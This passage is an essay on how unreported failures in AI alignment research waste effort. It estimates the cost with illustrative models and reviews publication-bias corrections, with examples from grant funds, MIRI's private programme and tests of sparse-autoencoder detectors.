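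His categories also describe whether a grant met expectations, not whether the idea worked. The fund later gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 for computing time to test whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also do so on hard ones. As Zhang and colleagues report, the resulting paper found that they don't do so naturally. A funder could reasonably call that grant a success, since it produced a clear answer and a public benchmark for a small sum, while a researcher who hoped to rely on such generalisation would see the idea as a failure. The next team therefore can't decide whether to build on an idea just from knowing that its grant "succeeded".

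### Who gets to see the answer

Sempere wrote up his findings grant by grant but kept that version private, because he thought a public verdict could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk and some of his judgements might be wrong. He shared the document with some of the fund's members, and several found it at least somewhat useful. This was probably fair to the grantees, but as a result the evaluation mainly helped the funder. Other researchers could learn that three grantees had been unsuccessful, but not what they had tried.

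The fund knows more about its grants than it publishes. When a critic complained about independent researchers whose grants had led to no published papers, someone replying on the fund's behalf asked for a list of them to compare with internal progress reports. The respondent agreed that the fund should publish more evaluations of its past grants. The fund had already commissioned some evaluations and been unhappy with the results, but it hoped to make them a priority, starting with technical AI safety. The critic and the fund could reach different conclusions about the same grant because only the fund had access to the internal report.

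Some grants are missing from the public record because grantees asked the fund not to report on them publicly. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees made this request, for grants worth $1.41 million, according to Bergal and colleagues. The fund paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million over the same period. If that total includes the 52 grantees' grants, about one grant in six and 12% of the money went unreported. In the following 11 months, 13 more grantees, with grants totaling $529,819, asked for no public report, and 25, with grants totaling $790,251, asked the fund to leave out their names.

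The reports list new grants, so most of these grantees must have made their request before they knew how their projects would turn out. Their requests should therefore hide future successes and failures in similar proportions, and it would be a mistake to count these projects as hidden failures. Some of the grantees may also have published their work later without naming the fund.

The requests still make silence harder to interpret. Outsiders know that 52 projects exist but not what they were about, so they can't check on them or work out which agendas they belonged to. An anonymous entry hides less, because it can still show the amount and purpose of a grant, but outsiders don't know whom to ask about what happened.

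Zhang, the main writer of the 2024 report, had become slightly more sceptical of anonymous grants over the previous year. The fund intended anonymity for people with sensitive personal reasons or for work that might be dangerous to publicise. Zhang suspected that some grantees were choosing it only because having a public funder can be annoying, which is understandable for each of them but leaves everyone else less informed. At least one other fund manager disagreed.

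### A programme that stayed private for two years

In 2017 MIRI began a search for new foundations for AI and kept the whole project private, so outsiders had neither a list of its parts nor any results to judge them by. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) made secrecy the default. In it, Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Some of his colleagues hoped that it might eventually help with every basic problem in alignment. In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress", though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later it announced that the project had largely failed.

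Between the 2018 policy and that announcement, MIRI's silence gave outsiders very little evidence. MIRI withheld good and bad results alike, so a quiet year was almost as likely if the work was going well as if it wasn't. To use illustrative figures again, if MIRI would have released 10% of successes and 5% of failures, silence would have lowered a 30% chance of success only to 29%. Someone who concluded in 2019 that the programme was failing would have turned out to be right, but the silence was not good evidence for that conclusion.

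MIRI accepted that its findings would be useful only if they eventually reached the people building AI. A complete solution would therefore probably have come out at some point, and each year without one made it a little less likely that MIRI had it. But the policy allowed very long delays, so two years of silence was too short to conclude much.

Not all donors took the silence as a good sign. At least one longtime MIRI donor stopped giving in 2018, citing the lack of disclosure as well as MIRI's large budget and reserves. MIRI had expected this kind of reaction and wrote that it would probably bear the full cost in lost funding, and that it could afford to because money was less of a constraint than before.

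Other donors continued to give. In 2020 MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. These donors may not have taken silence for success. Large donors may have seen more of the work than the public did, and they may have wanted to support MIRI's other programmes. A donor who trusted the people in charge could also have made a reasonable bet without seeing any results.

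Publishing everything might not have settled the matter either. In 2018 MIRI wrote that the progress it cared about showed mainly in abstract arguments, with few working demonstrations. Outside readers would have had to judge whether those arguments were sound, and MIRI thought most outsiders would see no practical use in the work. But specialists could have tried to find flaws in it, and MIRI acknowledged that withholding its work would mean less feedback from researchers elsewhere.

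The software engineers MIRI hoped to recruit may have had more at stake than the donors. The 2018 update was partly an invitation to join the new programme, and applicants had to weigh its leaders' optimism without being able to read its results first. When MIRI changed course in 2020, some of the programme's staff left for other jobs.

Judging MIRI's agenda by the research it did publish during this time was also a problem, though a smaller one. In 2020, MIRI considered its most interesting public work to be a new way of describing agents and their surroundings, and a theory of how to reason when the truth may lie outside all the hypotheses one is considering. MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole, and an outsider who read both pieces would not have learned that its largest programme was in trouble.

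The 2020 announcement ended the silence about the outcome, but researchers considering similar work still had to decide what "failed" meant. Soares explained that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main focus. This was partly because they thought the work was moving too slowly to be finished before someone built AI that matched or exceeded humans' general abilities. A researcher who expected such AI to take several decades longer could accept everything in the announcement and still think the idea worth another attempt.

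## How to estimate the hidden cost

Nobody has measured how much alignment research time goes into repeating unreported failures. The best-known figure for wasted research comes from medicine, where Chalmers and Glasziou (2009) estimated in *Avoidable waste in the production and reporting of research evidence* that more than 85% of research investment is lost to correctable problems. That figure doesn't measure the loss from hiding failures, so an estimate for alignment has to start from different quantities.

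### Where the 85% comes from

Chalmers and Glasziou divided medical research into four stages: choosing a question, designing the study, publishing it, and reporting it in a form others can use. They had evidence that roughly half of all studies fail at each of the last three. A study has to pass every stage to be useful, so the losses multiply.

Glasziou and Chalmers (2016) later set out the arithmetic for 100 projects in *Is 85% of health research really "wasted"?* Fifty reach full publication. Of these, 25 are reported clearly and completely enough to use, and about half of the 25 have no serious, avoidable design flaw. That leaves 12.5 useful projects and a loss of 87.5%, which they rounded down to 85%. If the world spends $200 billion a year on health research, the loss would be $170 billion a year.

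Multiplying in this way assumes that badly designed studies are as likely to be published as good ones. Glasziou and Chalmers cite evidence that the link between design quality and publication is modest. Even if every usable report came from a well-designed study, 25 projects would be useful and the loss would still be 75%.

The calculation leaves out duplication almost entirely. It counts an unpublished trial as one wasted project, whether nobody repeats it or ten other teams do. Glasziou and Chalmers call the resources spent on further research without access to the missing results "incalculable" and don't include them. The calculation comes closest to covering duplication at the design stage, where one of the faults it counts is planning a study without consulting reviews of earlier evidence. In one survey cited in the 2009 paper, only 11 of 24 trial authors knew of the relevant reviews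 when they designed their trials. But the evidence they missed was public, whereas the students who rebuild Ines's lie detector could not have found her results.

The 85% figure is also not specific to negative results, since it counts unpublished successes as waste, along with published successes whose treatments are poorly described. Most of the underlying evidence came from clinical trials. Chalmers and Glasziou thought it reasonable to assume that other research had the same problems, but they did not show it. Lee nevertheless applies the figure to all research and includes unpublished negative results in what he calls a primary driver of the waste.

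### A model that counts repeats

A more direct approach is to follow each failure to the repeats it leads to. In person-months per year,

cost = *N* × *u* × *k* × *c* × (1 − *b*).

*N* is the number of failed attempts in a year, and *u* is the share of them that go unreported. For each unreported failure, *k* is the average number of later repeats that a report would have prevented. Each repeat takes *c* person-months, and the team recovers a share *b* of that time as training or useful information.

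If Ines's detector is the only failure and it goes unreported, *N* and *u* are both 1. The two students' work counts as one repeat, so *k* is also 1 if her report would have stopped them. Each student works for four months, so *c* is 8 person-months. If a quarter of their work was useful anyway, not reporting the failure wasted 8 × 0.75 = 6 person-months.

The count *k* should include only redundant attempts, because a report that discourages a worthwhile repeat does harm. Each repeat should also count only once. If a third team builds the detector after the students, a report from either earlier team could have prevented that attempt, but it is still one repeat. The simplest convention is to assign each repeat to the most recent failure before it.

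The three cases below are illustrative, and none of their inputs comes from a measurement.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts per year (*N*) | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Share unreported (*u*) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Preventable repeats per unreported failure (*k*) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Person-months per repeat (*c*) | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Share recovered (*b*) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Preventable repeats per year | 8 | 60 | 320 |
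| **Cost in person-months per year** | **7** | **144** | **1,536** |

The estimated waste ranges from about seven months of one person's work in the low case to a full year of work by 128 people in the high case. The high estimate is about 200 times the low one, although no single input varies by more than a factor of five. Changing one input at a time from the middle case shows which inputs matter most.

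| Input changed | Cost at its low-case value | Cost at its high-case value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* | 58 | 288 | 5 |
| *N* | 72 | 288 | 4 |
| *b* | 72 | 192 | 2.7 |
| *u* | 96 | 192 | 2 |
| *c* | 108 | 216 | 2 |

The number of preventable repeats contributes most to the uncertainty here, and researchers know least about it. Most discussion of publication bias concerns *u*, which, along with *c*, contributes least.

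The estimate reaches either extreme only if five errors go in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some will offset each other, and the plausible range shrinks to roughly 30 to 370 person-months, a factor of about 13. (On a logarithmic scale, the spread of the product is the square root of the sum of the squared spreads of the inputs.) The errors may not be independent, though, because *u* and *k* are both likely to be high in a field where people rarely talk about failures.

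Nearly every repeat of a dead end fails, so it also counts as one of the *N* failed attempts. If the field stays the same size from year to year, *u* × *k* is therefore the share of all failed attempts that reports would have prevented. This is 8% in the low case, 30% in the middle one and 80% in the high one. The 80% share is hard to believe for a whole field. Ideas converged about that much in ARC's contest, but everyone there was answering the same question. Lowering the share to 40% would halve the high estimate to 768 person-months.

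### How many people and projects there are

The number of failed attempts depends on how many people are making them. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work. The technical figure covers 67 active organisations and has grown by about 21% a year. It comes from an intuitive guess for each organisation, based on team web pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work.

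Readers found signs of both overcounting and undercounting. One noticed that an organisation appeared twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other. Another pointed out that the new count had raised the totals for past years, and inferred that the current total might need to be 50 to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200. But part of the increase in past totals came from a change of method. The older count modelled each organisation as starting with one person and growing steadily, while the newer one used its present size for every year since it was founded.

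The definition of the field matters even more than these errors. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on a single approach, adjusting models by optimising their output. Most of them train AI companies' products, and including them all could come close to doubling the total. The estimate for unlearning, which aims to remove specific knowledge or abilities from a model, is only 10 to 50. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026) suggests more loosely, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

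With 600 people, the technical field has 7,200 person-months a year. The low case would use up 0.1% of that, the middle case 2% and the high case 21%.

The same total gives a rough estimate of *N*. If a quarter of the time goes into attempts that fail, and each takes four person-months, there are 450 failures a year. If half the time does, there are 900. *N* could therefore exceed the 400 used in the high case, even though the high case as a whole looks too pessimistic.

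Counting failures also requires deciding what one attempt is. Ines tried a second layer of the network, a larger SAE and a combination of twenty features, and someone could record this as one failure or four. The choice has little effect on the estimate if people make it consistently. Splitting her project into four raises *N* but lowers *c*, and their product, the total time spent on failed attempts, stays the same. An estimator can therefore skip the count and estimate the share of the field's time spent on failed attempts. If that share is a quarter, or 1,800 person-months, and the other inputs are those of the middle case, the estimate is 1,800 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 324 person-months, or 4.5% of the field's time.

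Grant records are another starting point. The Long-Term Future Fund paid out 327 grants in the 16 months to April 2023, or about 245 a year. Some of these paid for podcast episodes, meetups and a forecasting website, so fewer than 245 a year went to alignment research projects. Projects supported by other funders, companies and universities would add to that number.

### Following a complete set of grants

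Anyone with a complete list of projects can measure well the share of failures that go unreported. A funder could take every technical grant that ended about two years ago and ask each grantee what they set out to do, whether it worked, and when they stopped. For each failure, the funder would give someone who doesn't know the grantee a short description of the idea and two hours to find out whether anybody had tried it. The failures this person cannot find are the unreported ones.

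This would not take a huge sample. If the funder learns of 60 failures and the searcher misses 36 of them, the estimate of *u* is 60%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. That range excludes the values in both the low and the high case.

Grantees who never published may also be the ones who don't answer the funder's questions. If another 20 projects failed, their grantees didn't reply and none of the failures was public, the true share would be 56 out of 80, or 70%. Asking mentors as well as grantees would reduce this problem, and so would asking early. Glasziou and Chalmers cite research suggesting that study data disappear at about 7% a year, which would leave about half after ten years. People may forget why they dropped an idea even sooner.

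The funder would have to do most of this itself, since the public list leaves out grantees who asked for privacy. The results would describe only its own grantees. A fund that supports many newcomers will see more short, inconclusive projects than a company with a permanent research team, so extrapolating from the fund's failures and its share of the field could give the wrong total for the field.

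### Counting failures from two lists

Two partial lists can give an estimate of the total when no complete list exists. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

Suppose mentors name 40 failed projects from the past year, and a survey of fellows produces 30, with 12 projects on both lists. The survey picked up 12 of the mentors' 40, or 30%. If it picked up the same share of all failures, its 30 projects are 30% of the total, which must be

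40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The two lists together contain 58 different projects (40 + 30 − 12), which leaves an estimated 42 on neither. With lists this short, chance alone could move that estimate by about 30 in either direction.

A larger error arises if the lists are not independent, because well-known failures are more likely to appear on both. Suppose there are really 200 failures, of which 50 are well known and 150 obscure. The mentors name 30 of the well-known ones and 10 of the obscure ones, while the survey finds 20 and 10. If the lists are independent within each group, they should share about 12 well-known failures and perhaps one obscure one. The lists again have 40 and 30 names with 12 or 13 in common, so the formula again gives about 100, half the true number.

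Estimating the two groups separately would fix this in principle, but the two lists share too few obscure failures for a reliable estimate. With one project in common, the estimate for that group is 10 × 10 / 1 = 100, and with none in common there is no estimate. Longer lists would help, as would a third list from a different kind of source.

Lists can also overlap too little. If the mentors mostly work at companies and the survey mostly reaches independent researchers, the two lists might share only 3 projects instead of 12, which would raise the estimate from 100 to 400. Failing to recognise the same project under two names also raises the estimate. Missing 3 of the 12 matches would bring it to 133.

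Failures that nobody would mention to a mentor or in a survey cannot appear on either list. In alignment, the main worry is failures that hardly anyone knows about, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

### Finding the repeats

Estimating *k*, the most uncertain input, requires information about later attempts. Researchers could report whether they have ever spent a month or more on an idea and then learned that someone else had tried it and given up. Lee claims that "every researcher" has had this experience, but offers no data. If each researcher had it once in a ten-year career, a field of 600 people would have 60 such discoveries a year, the same as the number of preventable repeats in the middle case.

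A survey would count only the repeats that people found out about. If researchers learn of one preventable repeat in four, 30 reported cases would imply 120. Some reported cases would not belong in *k*, because the earlier team had published its failure or because the later attempt differed enough to be worth making. The survey should also ask when the researcher learned of the earlier work and what they would have done if they had known at the start. People tend to overestimate how sensibly they would have behaved, so answers to the second question would probably make reports look better at preventing repeats than they are.

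Comparing the plans of abandoned projects can reveal duplicated effort that the researchers themselves never noticed. Fellowship programmes and funders already hold applications that describe what people planned to do. They could pool the plans of abandoned projects, remove the names, and have two researchers independently look for plans that match. The dates would show whether one project in each pair came after the other or both ran at the same time.

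Public grant descriptions are too vague for matching similar projects. For example, Bergal and colleagues list a "year-long stipend for shard theory and RL mechanistic interpretability research", which includes a broad approach to how AI systems form values and a method for studying them, but no particular idea. Two projects could fit that description without having anything important in common, so matching them would require the full applications.

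Matching can find a repeat only if both projects in the pair are in the collection, so incomplete coverage hides a larger share of repeats than of projects. If the collection holds a random 30% of all projects, it will contain both projects in only 9% of pairs. Five matches would then suggest about 56 repeats in the field as a whole, and finding no match would be very weak evidence that there are no repeats.

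### Months lost and months recovered

The length of a repeat is easier to estimate. Grants and fellowships cap the length of many projects. Bergal and colleagues list stipends for 4, 6 and 12 months and an 8-week programme for new alignment researchers. People often change direction before the money runs out, as Ines did with three weeks left, and the dates on their code can show when. The estimate should use the average length rather than the typical one, because a few year-long repeats can take more time than many short ones. If a report would have arrived halfway through the repeat, only the remaining months should count.

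The share recovered, *b*, is harder to measure and easier to exaggerate than any other input. Nearly everyone learns something in four months, but *b* includes only what they would not have learned by spending that time on an untried idea.

One way to estimate *b* is to show people the earlier team's report after they have finished and ask how much of their own project they would still have wanted to do. If the students would have kept one month of the four, *b* is about 0.25. A training programme could test this more reliably by randomly assigning some newcomers to repeat a known failure and others to read about it before starting something new, then comparing their later work. That would take years and a fairly large programme.

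### Whether news of a failure stops other projects

None of these methods shows how people would react to a report. The best evidence comes from drug development, where companies have to register trials and usually announce when they abandon a drug. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) followed 10,637 projects, each testing one drug for one disease, that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients.

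Krieger looked at how often companies stopped their own drug projects in the six months after a competitor's failure, and compared this with projects of the same age and for the same disease that had received no such news. He separated competitors by disease and by technology, meaning a drug's biological target and its effect on that target.

| Competitor's failed project | Change in the rate at which companies stopped |
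|---|---|
| Same disease, same technology | +109% |
| Different disease, same technology | +17% |
| Same disease, different technology | No significant change |

In 2018, for example, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug that worked the same way, citing a competitor's failure, and Bristol-Myers Squibb ended three trials.

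Drugs with the same target might also fail at about the same time for the same reason, without companies learning from each other. Krieger tested for this by looking only at projects that were probably too young to have results of their own, and found a similar response to competitors' failures. He also repeated the analysis counting "zombie" projects, which companies list as active but no longer develop, as stopped. This raised the average rate of stopping from 1.2% to 4% a quarter but hardly changed that response.

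If alignment researchers reacted in the same way, a report on Ines's detector would mainly affect other people building lie detectors from SAEs. It would have a small effect on people using SAEs for other tasks, and none on people trying to detect lies by other means. Estimates of *k* should therefore rely on close matches, because counting every later SAE project as a repeat that her report could have prevented would greatly overstate the cost.

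The response was also small in absolute terms. At an average rate of 1.2% a quarter, companies would stop two or three of every 100 projects within six months. After a close competitor's failure, they would stop about five, so most projects still continued. An alignment project is much easier to abandon than a clinical trial, and a report can also prevent projects from starting, an effect Krieger did not study. However, *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development* suggests that companies pay too little attention to less prominent, less damaging failures, which most alignment failures would be.

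Krieger also estimated that if companies had not learned from each other's failures in the same technology, there would have been 129 fewer terminations and 1,683 more quarters of active trials (a 3.7% increase). Even cautious assumptions about the cost of trials imply that companies moved more than $2 billion to other uses because of what they learned. The data cannot show whether the companies were right to stop, and some of the drugs they dropped might have worked, so this was not necessarily a saving.

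Like the model above, the estimate holds the number of projects that companies start fixed. Krieger found signs that this number would change. Companies with many competitors using the same technology seemed more willing to test risky drugs, perhaps because they expected to learn of problems in time from the others' results. Better reporting of alignment failures could similarly draw more people into popular agendas, which would offset part of the saving.

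### Costs the model leaves out

Person-months don't show how late a result arrives. If the field loses 2% of its time evenly across all its work, it falls behind by about one week a year. But suppose ten people need a working lie detector before they can build a monitoring system, and the two students developing the detector spend four months on a dead end. This adds eight person-months to the model's total, but the monitoring project may start four months late. People who expect advanced AI soon will consider such delays much more serious than the wasted wages.

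Unreported failures can also misdirect money even when no one repeats earlier work. Suppose a funder gives an agenda $3 million a year because its published record looks good. If the funder knew about the failures, it would move $1 million of that to work that achieves 50% more per dollar. Leaving the money where it is therefore wastes the equivalent of $500,000 a year.

For comparison, two of the grants that Bergal and colleagues describe imply stipends of roughly $8,000 and $18,000 a month. At $10,000 a month, the middle case comes to about $1.4 million a year. In this illustration, a mistaken decision about one agenda costs about a third as much as all the preventable repeats across the field. The loss is worse when money is short. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund put on hold about 40% of the grants that had met its standard, so a grant for a redundant project could have displaced a good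 one.

Some researchers may leave the field after a failure because they blame themselves. The students who rebuild the detector don't know that Ines got the same result, and may conclude that they are bad at research. If one of them leaves who would have done five more years of alignment work, the field loses up to 60 person-months, minus whatever a replacement would contribute. Two or three such departures a year could lose the field as much time as the middle case. Nobody has counted these departures, but a funder following up on its grants could ask people why they left.

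## How to correct the assessment of an agenda for missing failures

A funder comparing two agendas usually has little evidence beyond their published results, which underrepresent failures. The funder can correct for this if it knows roughly how often researchers report each kind of result.

### Dividing by the reporting rate

The simplest correction is to divide each published count by its reporting rate. Suppose an agenda has 18 published successes and 5 published failures, so it seems to succeed 78% of the time. If researchers report 90% of successes and 20% of failures, there were about 20 successes and 25 failures. The estimated success rate is 20 out of 45, or 44%.

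The result depends heavily on the reporting rate for failures, which is usually the less certain of the two.

| Reporting rate for failures | Estimated failures | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12.5 | 62% |
| 20% | 25 | 44% |
| 10% | 50 | 29% |

A funder should therefore measure this rate, for example by following up a complete set of its own grants, or else report the full range from 29% to 62%.

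The correction depends only on the ratio between the two reporting rates. A funder can therefore correct the success rate knowing just that successes are four or five times as likely as failures to become public.

Small counts add more uncertainty. With 3 published failures instead of 5, the estimate would be 57%, and with 7 it would be 36%. Counts can easily differ that much by chance. The method also can't correct a count of zero published failures, because zero divided by any reporting rate is zero. At a reporting rate of 20%, an agenda with 13 failures has about a 5% chance of having none published.

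### Fail-safe N

Statisticians have developed more elaborate tools for fields with many similar studies. Rosenthal proposed one of the oldest, now called fail-safe N, in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*. Fail-safe N estimates how many hidden null results would make a significant overall finding nonsignificant.

The calculation uses each study's *Z*, which is its estimated effect divided by the standard error of that estimate. For *k* published studies and the usual 5% threshold,

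fail-safe N = (sum of the *Z* values)² / 1.645² − *k*.

If nine studies each have a *Z* of 2, the sum is 18 and fail-safe N is about 111. Rosenthal thought publication bias was unlikely to matter if fail-safe N exceeded 5*k* + 10, which is 55 here (Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos, 2014, *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*). Fail-safe N can be very large. *A Generalized Publication Bias Model* (2008) quotes Rosenthal and Rubin's conclusion that file drawers were unlikely to hold more than 65,000 unpublished studies of how people's expectations affect others.

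The main objection to the formula is that it assumes the hidden studies average zero. If researchers publish the results that came out high by chance, the unpublished ones must average less than zero, and far fewer of them are needed to cancel the published effect. Nine hidden studies with a *Z* of −2 would completely cancel the nine in the example.

Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, shows how badly Rosenthal's formula can mislead. In his example, researchers run 1,000 studies of an effect that doesn't exist and publish only the 50 with the highest *Z* values. Those 50 seem to provide overwhelming evidence for the effect. According to the formula, it would take about 78 hidden studies for each published one, or 3,900 in all, to cancel the apparent effect, far above Rosenthal's threshold of 260. Yet the 950 unpublished studies are enough to cancel it.

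Fail-safe N also needs studies that test the same hypothesis, and the *Z* values from alignment experiments can make findings seem more certain than they are. In the Google DeepMind comparison of SAEs and linear probes, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used 3,850 examples to test how well the detectors coped with unfamiliar requests. With that many examples, even a small difference between two detectors can have a large *Z*, but a large *Z* shows only that one detector is better at recognising harmful requests in that dataset. It doesn't measure how SAEs would do on other tasks, which is most of the uncertainty about them.

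### Funnel plots and p-curves

A funnel plot shows each study's estimated effect against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely around the average and large ones lie close to it, forming a funnel. If researchers have withheld small studies with disappointing results, one side of the funnel will be sparse. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, advises using these plots only when there are enough studies, and warns that an uneven funnel doesn't prove publication bias. Small studies may differ from large ones for other reasons, such as testing a treatment on sicker patients.

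A plot for SAE detectors would have very few points. Smith and colleagues discuss comparisons with linear probes on harmful requests, biology-related misuse, deception and various other tasks. The effects probably differ across these tasks by more than sampling error, so the points would not scatter around a single average.

In *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024) tried a related method on machine-learning studies that diagnose brain disorders. Published accuracy in these studies tends to fall as datasets grow, although a properly trained model should improve with more data. They suppose that teams overfit small datasets and publish only results above some threshold, which would explain the decline. They then estimate the accuracy that models in each field would approach with unlimited data.

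| Diagnosis from brain scans | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Accuracy in a later large study |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% |

The corrected estimate for autism was still too optimistic. The method also assumes that the average performance of all models in a field follows one curve. This assumption is strong even for a single diagnosis, and it would be hard to defend for a set of alignment experiments that covers lies, grammar and harmful requests.

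A p-curve is the distribution of p-values among statistically significant results. If there is no real effect and researchers report their tests honestly, p-values below 0.05 are spread evenly, so about a fifth of them fall below 0.01. If there is a real effect and each study has an 80% chance of detecting it, nearly three quarters fall below 0.01. A p-curve can therefore show whether a set of published successes is likely to be mostly luck, without information about the failures.

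A p-curve works only if each study contributes an independent p-value for the hypothesis it was designed to test. Alignment papers often report an accuracy score and no p-value. When they do report one, readers may not know how many models, layers and settings the researchers tried first. A p-curve also can't show how many attempts failed, which a funder needs to know to judge an agenda.

### Selection models

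A selection model estimates how much more likely some results are to be published than others. *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2019) presents two ways to estimate this.

One method uses systematic replications to estimate how much statistical significance affects publication. Suppose researchers repeat a large set of published experiments at their original size. In 40 cases only the original result is significant, and in 4 cases only the repeat is. If significance had no influence on publication, the two outcomes should be about equally common, so the imbalance implies that significant results were ten times as likely to be published as nonsignificant ones.

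The other method needs only the published estimates and their standard errors. If the size of the true effect is unrelated to a study's precision, the results of imprecise studies should look like those of precise studies with random noise added. Departures from that pattern show which results are missing.

Andrews and Kasy estimate that significant results in experimental economics and psychology were more than 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. For studies of whether minimum wages reduce employment, the ratio was about three. If these ratios applied to the agenda with 18 successes and 5 failures, its estimated success rate would be 11% with the first and 55% with the second. A ratio borrowed from another science therefore gives almost no guidance about alignment.

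Estimating the ratio from alignment papers would require dozens of close replications, or a large group of comparable estimates whose precision is unrelated to the true effect. Precision and the true effect may be related, however, because a company team with plenty of computing power can run larger tests and may also choose harder tasks. Andrews and Kasy also point out that their correction can't repair flaws in the studies themselves. If researchers compared an SAE detector with a weak baseline, the corrected estimate would still measure the detector's advantage over that baseline.

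### What works with a handful of unlike experiments

Counting attempts instead of papers makes a large difference. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE detectors on 113 datasets and found that they beat the baselines on only 2.2%. If each dataset had been a separate student's project, and only the students who beat the baselines had written papers, every published result would have been positive. Because the researchers reported all the results, readers learned more from this one paper than they would have from several papers about single successes. The 113 results are not fully independent, though, since a flaw in the SAEs could affect all of them.

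Readers should also check how strong the baselines were. Kantamneni and colleagues normally used the network's activity at the end of each text. When they let the SAE detectors use features from anywhere in the text, the share of datasets on which SAEs won rose to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the baseline could use the whole text too. In their *Takeaways* post, the paper's two lead authors, Subhash and Josh, describe another false success. SAEs seemed to win on some datasets with many wrong labels, but only when the researchers picked the best method after seeing the final test scores.

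A check like this can also change the corrected count. Suppose that 3 of the 18 published successes in the earlier example had beaten only a weak baseline. The remaining 15 correspond to about 17 real successes. The estimate of failures stays at 25 because it already includes failures that researchers presented as successes, so the success rate falls from 44% to 40%.

Experts can supply some of the missing failures, especially if the funder asks about particular attempts before asking for opinions. Suppose eight researchers who have used SAEs list every attempt they know of to put SAEs to practical use. Their lists contain 20 failures and 11 successes, and an outsider can find 6 of the failures and 10 of the successes. That suggests reporting rates of about 30% for failures and 91% for successes. People are more likely to remember prominent failures, so the true rate for failures is probably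 lower. The funder should include some researchers who have left the agenda, because they have less reason to defend it.

Researchers can also state in advance what results would make them give up. Suppose supporters of SAEs choose four tasks and agree that SAEs have a 60% chance of winning on each if they are as useful as hoped, and a 10% chance if they are not. If the tasks are independent, someone who starts out 40% confident in SAEs should drop to 23% after one loss and to between 2% and 3% after four. The supporters could reasonably agree to stop after four losses, but not after one.

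Writing these probabilities down makes people consider whether even a perfect version of the method would outperform the alternative. Smith and colleagues explained why they expected SAEs to have an advantage at recognising unfamiliar harmful requests. After seeing the results, they were much less sure that even the best possible SAE should beat a linear probe at this task. The dispute over what their experiment showed came to centre on that doubt.

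### Sparse autoencoders before the 2025 tests

Kantamneni and colleagues remarked on how few negative results there were and cited three cases in which SAEs had helped with a practical task: removing bias from a classifier, finding unwanted features in a model trained on human preferences, and stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code. The two negative results concerned separating geographical facts and removing knowledge about biological weapons. Three successes out of five is a 60% success rate. If researchers report 90% of successes and 20% of failures, the corrected rate is 25%.

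One or two more results would change this estimate substantially. Adding the negative result on film reviews that a researcher posted in 2023 would lower it to 18%. Adding two positive papers on SAE detectors that Kantamneni and colleagues also cite would instead raise it to 36%. The correction shows that the published record gave little reason for confidence, but five to seven cases are too few to establish a success rate.

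With so few cases, it is more practical to follow one claim and update its probability as evidence arrives. Take the claim that SAEs will beat simpler methods at many tasks that matter for safety. Suppose a reader at first gave it a 25% chance, or odds of one to three. SAEs then scored well on the field's standard measures, and the reader doubled the odds to two to three, or 40%. For each later result, as for silence about a project, the reader multiplies the odds by the chance of the result if the claim is true and divides by its chance if the claim is false. The probabilities in this example are illustrative.

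### The 2025 tests

Kantamneni and colleagues trained detectors in conditions that should have favored SAEs: as few as two training examples, one answer much more common than the other, up to half the training labels wrong, and test data that differed from the training data. They then checked whether having SAEs as an extra option improved on the usual methods alone. SAEs brought no meaningful improvement on average in any of these conditions. With normal training data, newer kinds of SAE did slightly better than older ones, but the difference could have been due to chance.

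An SAE feature can fail on new data. One feature that responded to "living room" found the phrase in English sentences almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. This score is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

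Suppose the reader thinks there was a 40% chance of such poor results if the claim about SAEs is true, and a 90% chance if it is false. The odds that the claim is true then fall by more than half, and its probability goes from 40% to 23%.

Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests was closer to a practical safety task. The unfamiliar data included new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to put a dangerous-sounding text into capital letters. The linear probe scored more than 0.999. The SAE detectors generally scored lower, although the best single-feature detector came close in some cases.

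Alone, this result might lower the reader's estimate from 40% to 27%. But it came at about the same time as the results from Kantamneni and colleagues, and the two projects shared two authors and relied mainly on the same family of models and SAEs. A flaw in those SAEs could explain both results, so this one should lower the estimate by less, perhaps from 23% to 19%. Smith and colleagues also cite negative results on using SAEs to steer a model's behaviour. Steering is a different kind of task, so those results are more independent evidence and might lower the estimate to 15%.

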